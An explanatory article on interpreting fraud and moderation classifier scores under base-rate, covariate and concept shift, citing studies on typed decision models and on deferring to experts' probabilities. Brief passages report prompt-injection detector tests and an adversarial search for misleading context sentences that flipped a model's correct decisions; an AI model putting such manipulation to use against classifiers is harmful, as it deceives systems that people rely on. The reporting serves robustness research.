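Suppose a classifier calibrated at a 50% fraud rate scores 1,000 messages from a new mailbox. It gives 200 messages a score of 0.90 and 800 a score of 0.10, so the average is 26%. Using 26% as the base rate changes the 0.90 scores to 0.76 and the 0.10 scores to 0.04, which lowers the average to 18%. Repeating the adjustment of the original scores with each new average gives 15%, 14% and 13%, and the estimate settles at 12.5%. At that base rate, a score of 0.90 means a 56% probability of fraud.

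Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of two classes and applied them to test sets with other proportions. On artificial data with 10% of cases in the first class, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true proportion. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the EM estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%. The EM estimates are good enough to improve classification, but 14.7% for a true 10% is a large relative error, and Saerens and colleagues tested no share below 10%.

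They also proposed a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed. On the artificial data, it detected the change in every run and gave no false alarms when the proportions were still equal. Correcting when nothing had changed lowered accuracy on that data only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%.

### When these estimates fail

Low base rates are the hardest to estimate. With the error rates above, a classifier would flag 6.5% of a stream that contains 2% fraud, and three quarters of those flags would be false alarms. If the company believed the false-positive rate was 6% instead of 5%, it would estimate the base rate at 0.7%. If it believed the false-positive rate was 4%, it would estimate the base rate at 3.3%.

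An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, ran into this problem in April 2020. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that 1.5% of participants tested positive. The test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive. All but one of the methods in the reanalysis gave a confidence interval for prevalence that included zero, so nearly all the survey's positives could have been false.

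The formula can give a negative number. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model flagged nothing in one batch of conversations from an agent that handled transactions. The corrected estimate was zero or below, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the classifier's false-positive rate, which was 3.2% in that study. An agent should not treat such a zero as evidence that there is no fraud.

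A classifier that separates the classes poorly also needs far more data. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J², where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. J is 0.75 in the example above. At a J of 0.25, the variance would be about nine times as large. According to the same paper, if the classifier errs differently on two groups, correcting both with one set of error rates can get the direction of the difference between them wrong.

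*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out that EM has an additional weakness because it treats the classifier's outputs as true probabilities. If the scores are miscalibrated, the estimated base rate will generally be wrong too. Both methods also treat any change in the scores as a change in the base rate. If the marketing department's suppliers start sending urgent messages full of links, the scores rise and both methods give a higher fraud rate, even if fraud is no more common.

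### What newer methods add

Researchers have recently tried mostly to measure the uncertainty of these estimates or to weaken the assumptions behind them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the error-rate formula to language models that grade other models' answers and adds confidence intervals.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes a way to estimate the base rate in a new batch of cases. The method sorts scores into bins, uses labelled cases to learn how often positives and negatives fall into each bin, and then calculates which base rates could have produced the new batch's mix of scores. The scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as positives and negatives each score as they did in the labelled cases. The method gave narrower ranges for the base rate than existing methods when the classifier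 separated the classes well and there were many labelled cases relative to the size of the new batch.

A range of base rates is more useful to an agent than a single estimate, because the agent can use it to work out a range of probabilities for each message. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, a score of 0.90 from a classifier calibrated at a 50% base rate means a probability of fraud between 8% and 27%.

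*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method meant to rely less on calibrated scores than EM does. The method first counts the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest in order of falling confidence, corrects each score using the class shares counted so far, and adds the case's most likely class to the count. The method beat EM on two sets of images. It looks less suitable for rare fraud, because it would count every message with a 15.5% chance of being fraudulent as honest.

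EM's estimate is also fairly robust to stray cases that belong to none of the known classes. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves that the resulting error depends on the share of such cases, not on what they look like. This is less reassuring when the base rate is 2%, since even a 1% share of stray messages is half the rate the company is trying to estimate.

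### Typed decision models when class shares change

The correction needs a reference base rate, and a typed decision model doesn't have an obvious one for a question its caller has just written. To test how much this matters, Iqbal and colleagues compared Jev and two open typed decision models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, with the general-purpose Qwen models the open ones are based on. They also trained two conventional classifiers on each task, the stronger of which was DeBERTa-v3-large.

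The five public datasets covered requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150, 150 intents), requests to a home assistant (HWU64, 64 intents), financial news sentiment (FPB, three classes), hate speech (HateXplain, three classes) and question types (TREC-6, six classes). For the two intent datasets, the models chose among 18 to 22 intents that always included the right one, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

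To simulate prevalence shift at three strengths, the researchers drew new class shares at random around those in the training data and resampled the test cases to match. With only three classes, even the moderate shifts often put most of the cases into one class. The researchers specified 35 statistical tests before the main analysis.

On average, these shifts did little harm to calibration. Moderate shifts changed Jev's ECE by −0.010 to +0.014, depending on the dataset. The strongest shifts raised it by 0.005 to 0.025, compared with 0.001 to 0.010 for DeBERTa. Most of Jev's calibration error was present before the shares changed, with an ECE on the original test sets of 0.279 for hate speech and 0.095 for financial news.

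In the planned tests, financial news was the only dataset on which Jev's calibration worsened significantly more than DeBERTa's, by 0.017. This is weak evidence of a general difference because the researchers had already used the dataset's test cases while checking their code, and the gap shrank to 0.004 when they averaged over 2,000 sets of class shares instead of the original 50.

The averages are less reassuring for an agent because it works in one particular stream. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of answers on the original mix of cases. On financial news, moderate shifts raised Jev's error rate among accepted answers only from 20.5% to 20.9% on average. But a single shift could raise its error rate on hate speech by as much as 22 percentage points.

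### The implicit prior

Iqbal and colleagues used EM without a known reference base rate by substituting an *implicit prior*, the model's average probability for each class over a batch of unlabelled cases from the original mix. The idea is that the formula should divide by the class shares that the model's scores imply, even if the true shares differ. For financial news, Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

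The table shows Jev's average ECE under moderate shifts. The recalibration in the last column requires labelled cases from the original mix, and the other columns show the ECE without it.

| Dataset | No correction | EM with the implicit prior | EM with the true original shares | Recalibration on labelled cases, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| HWU64 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
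| Financial news | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.071 |
| TREC-6 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.037 |

On financial news and hate speech, EM with the implicit prior reduced the error, and the planned tests confirmed both improvements. EM with the true class shares from the original data produced a much larger error than no correction. Those shares are the wrong reference for a model whose scores don't reflect them, because the formula divides by shares that the scores don't contain. EM then treats the model's existing bias against "neutral" as a change in how many sentences are neutral. This mistake is closely related to counting a base rate twice.

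Even with the implicit prior, EM may misjudge the new shares, because the average probability can be right while individual probabilities are wrong. Jev also gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the adjustment can't correct these because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

Knowing the exact new class shares would not have solved the problem either. When the researchers supplied them, Jev's ECE was still 0.063 on financial news and 0.183 on hate speech. Recalibrating on labelled cases did better on both because it also corrected errors unrelated to the base rate.

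### How many labels are worth collecting

If labels help this much, a company might do better to train its own classifier. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a trained model needs to beat Jev on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on each task's labels and used the same labels to train an adapter, a small add-on, for Qwen3.5-4B. They tested only certain numbers of labels, so most of the results are ranges.

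| Dataset | Labels for DeBERTa to overtake Jev | Labels for the Qwen adapter to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 | Not clearly, even with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a narrow margin |

The narrow lead on CLINC150 disappeared when the researchers set aside part of the 2,500 labels to choose the best version of the model, as a company would have to. Otherwise, a few hundred to a few thousand labels were enough. Better classification did not always bring better calibration. With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of 32%.

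The vendors' special training for decisions did not reliably improve results. Nimble-9B was better calibrated than the Qwen model it is based on for both intent datasets, but its macro-F1 on financial news was 12 points lower. Tev1-4B seemed to beat its base model by 10 points on financial news, but the lead disappeared when the researchers gave the base model a more ordinary prompt.

The study tests base-rate correction under favorable conditions, because resampling changes the class shares but not the texts within each class. None of the five tasks was a yes/no question about a rare event, so the results don't show how well the implicit prior would work for fraud with a 2% base rate. Jev's probabilities were also unstable, differing by as much as 0.29 across four runs on the same 500 cases per dataset, though its chosen answer rarely changed.

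## When the inputs or the question differ from those the classifier was tested on

The base-rate correction may not be enough if the mail comes from different kinds of senders than the mail in the vendor's sample, if the company and the vendor define fraud differently, if fraudsters learn what gets through, or if the vendor replaces the model.

### A new mix of inputs

*Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur while the chance that a given input is positive stays the same. It can make a score miscalibrated if the score was calibrated only on average. Of the 100 messages scored 0.90 in the earlier example, 97.5% of those from unknown senders were frauds (78 of 80), compared with 60% of those from established suppliers (12 of 20), so a change in the mix of senders would change the overall share of frauds at that score.

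Suppose the agent moves to the accounts department's mailbox, where suppliers send 80% of the messages that score 0.90. Neither group has changed, but the share of frauds at that score is now

0.20 × 0.975 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.675

The difference may not show up in the overall base rate. If fraud still makes up 2% of all mail in the new mailbox, the prior-shift formula leaves the 0.90 unchanged.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that a classifier stays calibrated under covariate shift exactly when the inputs that receive each score have the same average true probability in the old stream and the new one. The accounts mailbox fails this condition because messages scored 0.90 have an average true probability of 0.675 there, compared with 0.90 in the old stream. It would meet the condition if suppliers still sent a fifth of the messages scored 0.90, even if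 they sent most of the other mail. A change in the inputs therefore doesn't prove that the scores are no longer calibrated.

Covariate shift and prior shift can produce the same scores but call for different responses, so an agent can't tell from the scores alone which response is right. In the previous section's example of 1,000 messages from a new mailbox, the EM method assumed prior shift and estimated that the base rate was 12.5% and that a score of 0.90 meant a 56% probability. But the new mailbox may instead receive more of the harmless kinds of message, with the scores still right for each kind. In that case, the base rate is the plain average of the scores, 26%, and a score of 0.90 means a 90% probability. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that this average is accurate under covariate shift, whereas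 methods such as EM address prior shift.

A vendor can also measure error rates on text placed where it would not normally appear. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent reads. Li first pasted short user queries into the output of an email tool. A language model used as a reference wrongly flagged 25.0% of the harmless queries there, compared with 3.3% when they came from the user. Li then used forum posts and encyclopedia passages, which do normally appear in tool outputs. Neither that model nor Jev wrongly flagged any of these, whether they came from a tool or from the user.

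### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* recalibrates scores for a new stream using old labelled cases. The analyst counts each case in proportion to how much more common such inputs have become:

w(x) = frequency of x in the new stream ÷ frequency of x in the old sample

In the example, unknown senders fell from 80% to 20% of the messages scored 0.90, a weight of 0.25. Suppliers rose from 20% to 80%, a weight of 4. The weighted share of frauds in the old sample is then

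(78 × 0.25 + 12 × 4) / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) = 67.5 / 100

This is correct for the new mailbox, and it took no new labels. Real messages differ in far more than their sender, so the weight can't be found by counting the inputs that resemble x. One method that Moreo describes is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the second classifier gives a message a probability d of being new, and the two samples are equally large, the message's weight is d / (1 − d).

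Large weights make the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. The 20 supplier messages now have 80% of the total weight, and if 10 of them had been frauds instead of 12, the estimate would have been 59.5%. The 100 labelled cases provide about as much information as 31 equally weighted ones. If the old sample had contained no supplier mail, reweighting could not have corrected for its absence. A company can try the method on its own past mail, but an agent that only buys scores can't, because the vendor holds the labelled cases.

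### What tests on images show

Most evidence on calibration under covariate shift comes from image classifiers. According to Moreo, a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found that ordinary recalibration falls short when the new data differ from the old. Researchers have since proposed many methods designed for shift.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared calibration methods designed for shift with simpler ones on eight tasks. They trained 420 models and used natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides from laboratories with other staining protocols. The specialised methods often gave no significant advantage. Adding a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration set helped single models most. With that addition, plain temperature scaling did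 at least as well as a method designed for shift.

The textures probably help because the classifier can't be right about them, so the fitted temperature rises and confidence falls on every image. That would also explain why better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original kind of data. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models, the textures often did harm. Class proportions also changed in four of the eight tasks, so the study doesn't isolate covariate shift.

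Dong and colleagues propose a method that avoids importance weights. It uses unlabelled inputs from the new stream during training and adjusts the classifier until old and new inputs with the same score have the same estimated chance of being positive. In their hardest test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and applied them to photographs of house numbers. The method reduced one small network's ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, while temperature scaling left it at 61.3%. Recalibration with labels from the photographs lowered it to 1.0%, so labels from the new stream helped much more than the new method did. A customer of a hosted service can't use the new method, because it requires retraining the classifier.

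### When the provider means something else by "harmful"

*Concept shift* is a change in what counts as a positive for a given input. Suppose an online pharmacy's agent screens customers' questions with a moderation service. The provider counts all questions about high drug doses as harmful, but the pharmacy allows its agent to answer them. If the provider's scores are perfectly calibrated, 90 of every 100 messages that score 0.90 are harmful by the provider's definition. If 50 of those 90 are permitted dosage questions, only 40 of the 100 messages break the pharmacy's policy.

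Recalibrating on the pharmacy's own labelled messages would map a score of 0.90 to 0.40. The new score is right on average, but the dosage questions and the dangerous ones would still share it, so the agent couldn't use it to tell them apart. The service may also give low scores to messages that only the pharmacy forbids.

Li had a language model apply a written safety policy to 540 requests from public datasets, and its verdicts matched the datasets' labels on only 72.8%. Some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes rather than differences in definition. Still, a classifier that reproduced the dataset labels perfectly would disagree with the model's reading of the policy on more than a quarter of the requests.

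In language research, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested Jev as a substitute for the classifiers in 24 published papers. With a simple prompt, Jev was an adequate replacement on 12 of 46 test sets. Where it scored lower, the most common cause was a labelling convention that the label's name doesn't state but that a classifier can learn from examples. Fine-tuning a large open model on the papers' labels closed 97% of the gap.

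### Option names can override definitions

The pharmacy could write its policy into a typed decision model's definition of "harmful", but this works only if the model follows the definition when it conflicts with the option's name.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested this on 1,200 two-option questions about invoices, agent logs, security alerts and customer complaints. They exchanged the definitions of the two options and left the names in place, so that "yes" might stand for "no human attention is warranted". A model that reads definitions should choose the same definition as before and return the other name. The table shows how often the chosen definition changed for Jev and for two open models, Laya and Open-Jev. (Open-Jev answered 600 additional questions.)

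| Option names | Jev | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
| false / true | 31.9% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| rejected / accepted | 13.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| A / B | 1.7% | 6.0% | 26.0% |

When Sun and colleagues sent the same requests twice, at most 1.3% of Jev's decisions changed, so its result for "yes" and "no" is far outside the range of noise. The effect was larger in the test mentioned earlier from *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026), where about half of Jev's answers changed.

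Callers are more likely to choose a name with a broader everyday meaning than its definition, such as "harmful" in the pharmacy's policy, than to define "yes" as "no". *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports a similar test on open models. It used support tickets written for the test and put the rule for handling them only in the definitions, for example that a customer on a certain plan wants a refund. One version of Laya was right 74.2% of the time when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named "A" and "B".

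Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to one expression in Laya's code, which puts each option's name in front of its definition before the text reaches the model. VON, another open model, receives only the definitions, and its answers didn't depend on the names. Removing the names from Laya's input eliminated the effect, and adding them to VON's input produced it. Jev's code is closed, so nobody outside TypeSafe can check whether the effect has the same cause there.

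Neutral names are sensible when the rule is in the definitions, but they lower accuracy when the name itself is informative. On ordinary classification tasks, the accuracy of the same version of Laya fell from 84.9% to 79.7% when letters replaced the names. Sun and colleagues saw a much larger drop, from 56.4% to 27.8%, on questions with three to 16 options. Jev's accuracy on the two-option questions was about the same with neutral names.

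A confidence threshold doesn't catch these errors, because Laya's most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong when names contradicted definitions. All four open decision models that Azizi and colleagues tested also mishandled negation. Putting "Is it false that" in front of a yes/no question barely changed the returned probability. If Jev has the same fault and returns 0.90 for "Is it false that this message is honest?", the 0.90 may be the probability that the message is honest.

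### Option order, wording and added context

The order of the options shouldn't matter either. Li reversed the order for 1,000 agent decisions, which changed 1.8% of Jev's answers and 30.3% of Laya's. Some of Jev's stability came from questions about which language model should handle a request, for which it chose the cheap model 99.5% of the time. Changing the wording of the instructions had a larger effect, moving both models' accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points per task. That range also includes differences between two samples of cases.

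Jev is much less stable on hard questions. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of it on 1,700 exam questions, with the options in eight different orders. Of the answers that were right at first, 27.0% to 27.8% became wrong in at least one later order, compared with 8.8% to 9.2% when the same order was repeated eight times. Accuracy stayed near 50% because other answers changed from wrong to right, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the instability. Developers can prevent this sensitivity to order by having the model process each option separately before comparing them. Antunes and colleagues built such a model, and shuffling the options changed none of its 905 answers.

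Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, added background sentences that fit the input and left the correct answer unchanged. Of 508 decisions that Jev had got right, 2.2% switched to its highest-ranked wrong answer after a single neutral sentence was added. When the researchers searched for misleading sentences, with up to 64 attempts per decision, they succeeded for 61.4% of the decisions. High initial confidence offered limited protection, since the search overturned 45.5% of the decisions in which Jev had given the correct option a score of at least 0.9. Human judges reviewed a sample of the successful additions from all four systems in the study and found that most were natural and contained no good reason to change the answer.

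These questions tested knowledge, reasoning and choice of tools, so the percentages don't carry over directly to fraud. They show that a low rate of accidental errors is weak evidence of what a determined writer can achieve. The search also relied on Jev's probabilities, so a company has good reason not to reveal scores to the people who send it messages.

### Senders who adapt and models that change

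When fraudsters learn how to get low scores, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a message is honest. Suppose the mail room's classifier used to flag 80% of frauds and now flags only 40%, while still flagging 5% of honest messages. Of every 1,000 messages, 12 frauds now go unflagged instead of four, and the share of frauds among unflagged messages rises from 0.4% to 1.3%.

This also makes methods that estimate a base rate without labels inaccurate. The flagged share falls from 6.5% to 5.7%, and the error-rate formula from the previous section gives a base rate of 0.9% because it still uses the old 80% detection rate. The company would conclude that fraud had halved when it had only become harder to detect.

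A new model version can also invalidate the company's thresholds and recalibration even if overall accuracy doesn't visibly change, because two versions with equal accuracy can assign different probabilities to the same message. Song and colleagues found similar accuracy in Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14, which made 845 and 840 errors respectively on the first presentation of their 1,700 questions, but those totals don't show whether the two versions assign the same probabilities.

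### Signs an agent can see from outside

An agent can't inspect the vendor's model or its reference population, but it can compare inputs, scores and outcomes over time.

| What the agent observes | What it can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A message in a language or format the vendor didn't test | The vendor's tests give little evidence about this score | Whether the score is wrong |
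| A change in the share of high scores | The mail, the senders' methods or the model has changed | Whether fraud has become more or less common |
| A second classifier can tell new messages from old ones | The inputs have changed | Whether calibration has suffered |
| Stored test messages get different scores | The model or the service has changed, if the differences exceed normal noise | Whether the new scores are better or worse |
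| The answer depends on option names or order | This probability partly reflects the way the agent asked | Which answer is right |
| Fraud rates at a given score differ from the score | The scores are miscalibrated for this stream | Which kind of shift caused it |

The simplest way for the company to check for a silent version change is to resend the same stored test messages regularly and compare the answers. When Li repeated 1,080 decisions a day later, with the same version number on every call, five of Jev's answers changed. Fifty changes in a similar set would point to a new model. Answers to harder questions vary more between identical runs, so the company should first measure that variation on its own set.

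Asking the question in two ways can help identify wrong answers on individual messages. Azizi and colleagues sent each support ticket to Laya once with meaningful option names and once with letters. The two answers disagreed on 19% of tickets, and about 90% of the original answers to those tickets were wrong. Accuracy on the remaining tickets was 89.2%, compared with 74.2% overall. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that it is wrong, especially when the requests are identical. Song and colleagues found that when Jev gave the same answer to an exam question in eight identical requests, that answer was correct only 54% to 55% of the time.

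An agent can also estimate a classifier's accuracy on new cases from its confidence. In one method that Moreo reviews, the analyst finds a confidence threshold such that the share of labelled cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. Suppose the classifier was right on 85% of old cases, and 85% of them had a confidence above 0.70. If only 60% of new cases do, its estimated accuracy on them is 60%. The estimate fails if the classifier becomes confidently wrong, as Laya did when names and definitions conflicted. Moreo proves that, under shift, a perfect solution to any one of three problems (estimating accuracy, estimating the base rate and calibrating scores) would solve the other two.

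Comparing scores with outcomes is the only direct test of calibration, and even a few outcomes can help. If the company investigates 20 messages that scored 0.90 and finds 15 frauds, the classifier may still be calibrated, since a calibrated one would produce 15 or fewer about 4% of the time. If it finds only 34 frauds among 50 such messages, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

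Outcomes at a second score can show whether the base rate is the only thing that changed, because a change in the base rate alone multiplies the odds of fraud at every score by the same factor. In the accounts mailbox, the fraud rate among messages scored 0.90 fell from 90% to 67.5%, which divides the odds by 4.3. If a lower base rate were the whole cause, only about 19% of messages scored 0.50 would be frauds. If half of them still are, the base-rate formula can't fit both results, and the company needs to recalibrate on labels from the new mailbox.

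## How to use a score whose calibration is unknown

An agent often has to act on a score before anyone has collected outcomes to check it against. For example, a service might return 0.90 when the vendor hasn't disclosed its reference base rate and the company has no labelled messages from that stream. Philosophers and statisticians have studied a similar problem with human experts, who also state probabilities without sharing the evidence behind them.

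### Adopting the expert's number

One answer is to defer. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, takes the standard definition from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, who in 1988 defined an expert as someone whose probability an agent adopts as its own on learning it. For a fraud score, that means

P(fraud | the score is s) = s

This equation matches the definition of calibration, except that P is now the agent's own probabilities instead of population frequencies. Roussos accepts that deferring to an expert amounts to treating the expert as calibrated, and defends it as a reasonable simplification. An agent that doesn't know which way the expert errs should still expect to do better with the expert's number than with its own uninformed guess.

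That defence is weak in the mail room. The company knows that 2% of its messages are fraudulent and that developers often calibrate on samples with far more fraud, so it has good reason to think that a score of 0.90 is probably too high.

### Treating the number as evidence

The other answer is to treat the score as an observation, like a reading from an instrument with unknown markings. The agent asks how often this classifier returns 0.90 for frauds and how often for honest messages:

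posterior odds = prior odds × P(score of 0.90 | fraud) / P(score of 0.90 | honest)

Peter Morris developed this approach in two papers (1974 and 1977) for decision makers who consult experts. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1979) similarly treated a person's stated probabilities as measurements that contain error. On this view, a score of 0.90 need not mean a 90% probability of fraud. If a classifier returned 0.90 mostly for honest messages and 0.10 mostly for frauds, an agent that knew this could use it just as well as a classifier with the usual scale.

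*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) accepts this as the correct standard but points out that it requires the agent to have a probability for every number each expert might report, under every hypothesis. Two experts reporting on two propositions in steps of 0.1 already give the agent more than 300,000 combinations to consider. An agent that has just met an expert also has no basis for most of those probabilities.

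Roussos adds two objections. The first is that a layperson's prior opinion about hurricanes is nearly worthless, so it seems wrong for it to affect what they believe after hearing from a meteorologist. The second is that the content of the report affects the listener's belief only through their expectations about what the expert would report, which also seems wrong. Both objections are strongest when the listener knows nothing about the subject. In the mail room, the prior comes from the company's past investigations, so ignoring it would waste good evidence.

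Roussos points out that deferring to experts is difficult when they disagree. An agent that adopts each score in turn ends up with the last one it received. If one fraud classifier returns 0.90 and another returns 0.20, the agent's probability would depend on the order in which it called them.

### What kind of expert a classifier is

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished database experts, who deserve deference because they have more information, from analyst experts, who deserve it because they are better at judging what the information supports. A fraud classifier has some of both qualities. Its developers fitted it to many past messages the agent has never seen, and it may weigh features of the wording better than the agent can. But it usually receives only the current message and whatever the agent sends with it, while the agent may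 also know the supplier's payment history.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes how to defer in such a case. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser a "guru" if you defer to her judgement in this way while adding your own information X:

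P(fraud | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(fraud | X)

In the earlier example, only 60% of the messages from established suppliers that the classifier scored 0.90 were frauds. An agent that adopts 0.90 as its probability of fraud ignores who sent the message. Taking X to be the sender's status as an established supplier gives 0.60 instead.

An agent usually can't get a fixed classifier to account for new evidence, so it has to adjust the probability itself. Suppose the corrected probability of fraud is 15.5%, and the agent finds a letter from last month in which the supplier announced its change of bank. If such letters precede half of honest requests but only one fraud in 50, the letter's likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.50, or 1 to 25. The odds of fraud fall from 9 to 49 to about 1 to 136, a probability of 0.7%. This assumes that the existence of a letter is independent of the score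 among frauds and among honest requests.

With a typed decision model, the agent could instead include the letter in the text it sends. The agent then wouldn't have to make the estimate itself, but it would depend on the model to give the letter the right weight.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a good adviser. If a trusted forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that something was wrong with the forecaster. An agent that sees a score of 0.99 for the company's own automatic payroll notice should likewise suspect a fault in the classifier or the request.

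Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, found a different problem with adopting an expert's probabilities, which is that the rule becomes inconsistent if the expert might be unsure whether its own opinions deserve deference. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to use the expert's opinions over one's own for any decision, and prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate on every reasonable measure. One can also defer on some questions and not on others. *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* similarly ties trust on a question to expected accuracy on that question.

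By this standard, the agent shouldn't adopt raw scores from a classifier calibrated at a 50% fraud rate. In the earlier example, such a classifier gave 0.90 to 9 frauds and 49 honest messages out of 1,000. Suppose it gave every other message 0.37, as calibration at 50% would require. Its Brier score in the mail room would be 0.169, far worse than the 0.0196 from always answering 2%. Correcting the same scores for the base rate would bring the Brier score down to 0.0185, slightly better than always answering 2%, so the agent shouldn't ignore them either.

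### Averaging and multiplying

Easwaran and colleagues object on several grounds to averaging probabilities, which would turn the classifier's 0.90 and the base rate of 0.02 into 0.46. The result depends on the order in which the opinions arrive. Someone who starts at 0.3 and averages with 0.5, then with 0.8, ends at 0.6, while the opposite order gives 0.525. An average also can't be more extreme than the opinions that went into it. If one doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and a colleague independently reaches 96%, the first doctor should become more confident, but averaging lowers that confidence to 96.5%.

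Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) studied when rules for combining experts are consistent with Bayes' rule. Even if two classifiers are perfectly calibrated and the agent would adopt either score on its own, averaging the scores is consistent only if they always agree. For averaging to be consistent, the messages that the first classifier scores 0.90, for example, would have to average 0.90 on the second, and the reverse would also have to hold, at every score. Scores that differ can't satisfy both conditions.

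Easwaran and colleagues recommend a rule they call Upco, which multiplies odds. The two doctors' odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 multiply to about 768 to 1, or 99.8%. For the classifier's 0.90 and the 2% base rate, Upco gives 15.5%, the same result as the base-rate correction with a reference base rate of 50%. Upco treats a report of 0.5 as no evidence either way, which is right for a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest messages.

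If a classifier is calibrated to a 2% fraud rate, a score of 0.02 is neutral, and Upco would count the rarity of fraud twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, give a general fix for opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin. If you know the other person's prior, you divide it out before multiplying. If you don't, the result mixes their prior with yours, which Pettigrew and Weisberg say can be desirable if the other person's prior reflects some insight. The vendor's choice of training sample reflects no insight into this mail room, so the agent has no reason to want the vendor's prior mixed in.

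The neutral point also changes with the number of options. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice says it is either 8 or 9 April, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If you treat "8 April or not" as a yes/no question, her 0.5 is neutral and your probability for 8 April stays at 1 in 365. Multiplying your probabilities by hers for all 365 days and rescaling correctly raises it to one half. An agent that gets probabilities for several options should combine all of them with its own, not just the one for the option it cares about.

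### A model with two unknowns

The agent can avoid assigning a likelihood to every possible score by assuming a simple relationship between scores and evidence:

log likelihood ratio = a + b × (log-odds of the score)

Here *b* is a slope, not the base rate. Platt scaling fits the same line, with the prior log-odds included in its intercept, but uses enough labelled cases that the slope and intercept can be treated as known. The agent is unsure of both, so it considers several values and gives each a weight.

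The slope *b* measures how much of the score's apparent evidence is real. At b = 1, differences between scores carry as much evidence as they would from a calibrated classifier. At b = 0.5, they carry half as much on the log-odds scale, and at b = 0 they carry none. The intercept *a* mostly reflects the reference base rate. If a score equal to that rate is neutral, *a* equals −b times the log-odds of the rate, so *a* is 0 when the rate is 50%. The table applies four combinations to the score of 0.90.

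| a | b | What the values would mean | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Calibrated at a 50% base rate | 9 | 15.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | Reference base rate of 50%, evidence overstated | 3 | 5.8% |
| 3.89 | 1 | Calibrated at a 2% base rate | 441 | 90.0% |
| 1.95 | 0.5 | Reference base rate of 2%, evidence overstated | 21 | 30.0% |

Suppose the agent knows that the reference base rate was 50% but, after seeing the score, thinks slopes of 1 and 0.5 are equally likely. Those slopes give fraud probabilities of 15.5% and 5.8%, so the agent should use their average, about 10.6%. If it instead trusts a slope of 1 but thinks reference base rates of 50% and 2% are equally likely, the probabilities are 15.5% and 90%, and their average is about 53%. The agent should average the probabilities, not the values of a. Averaging the values of a would give 56% in the second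 case.

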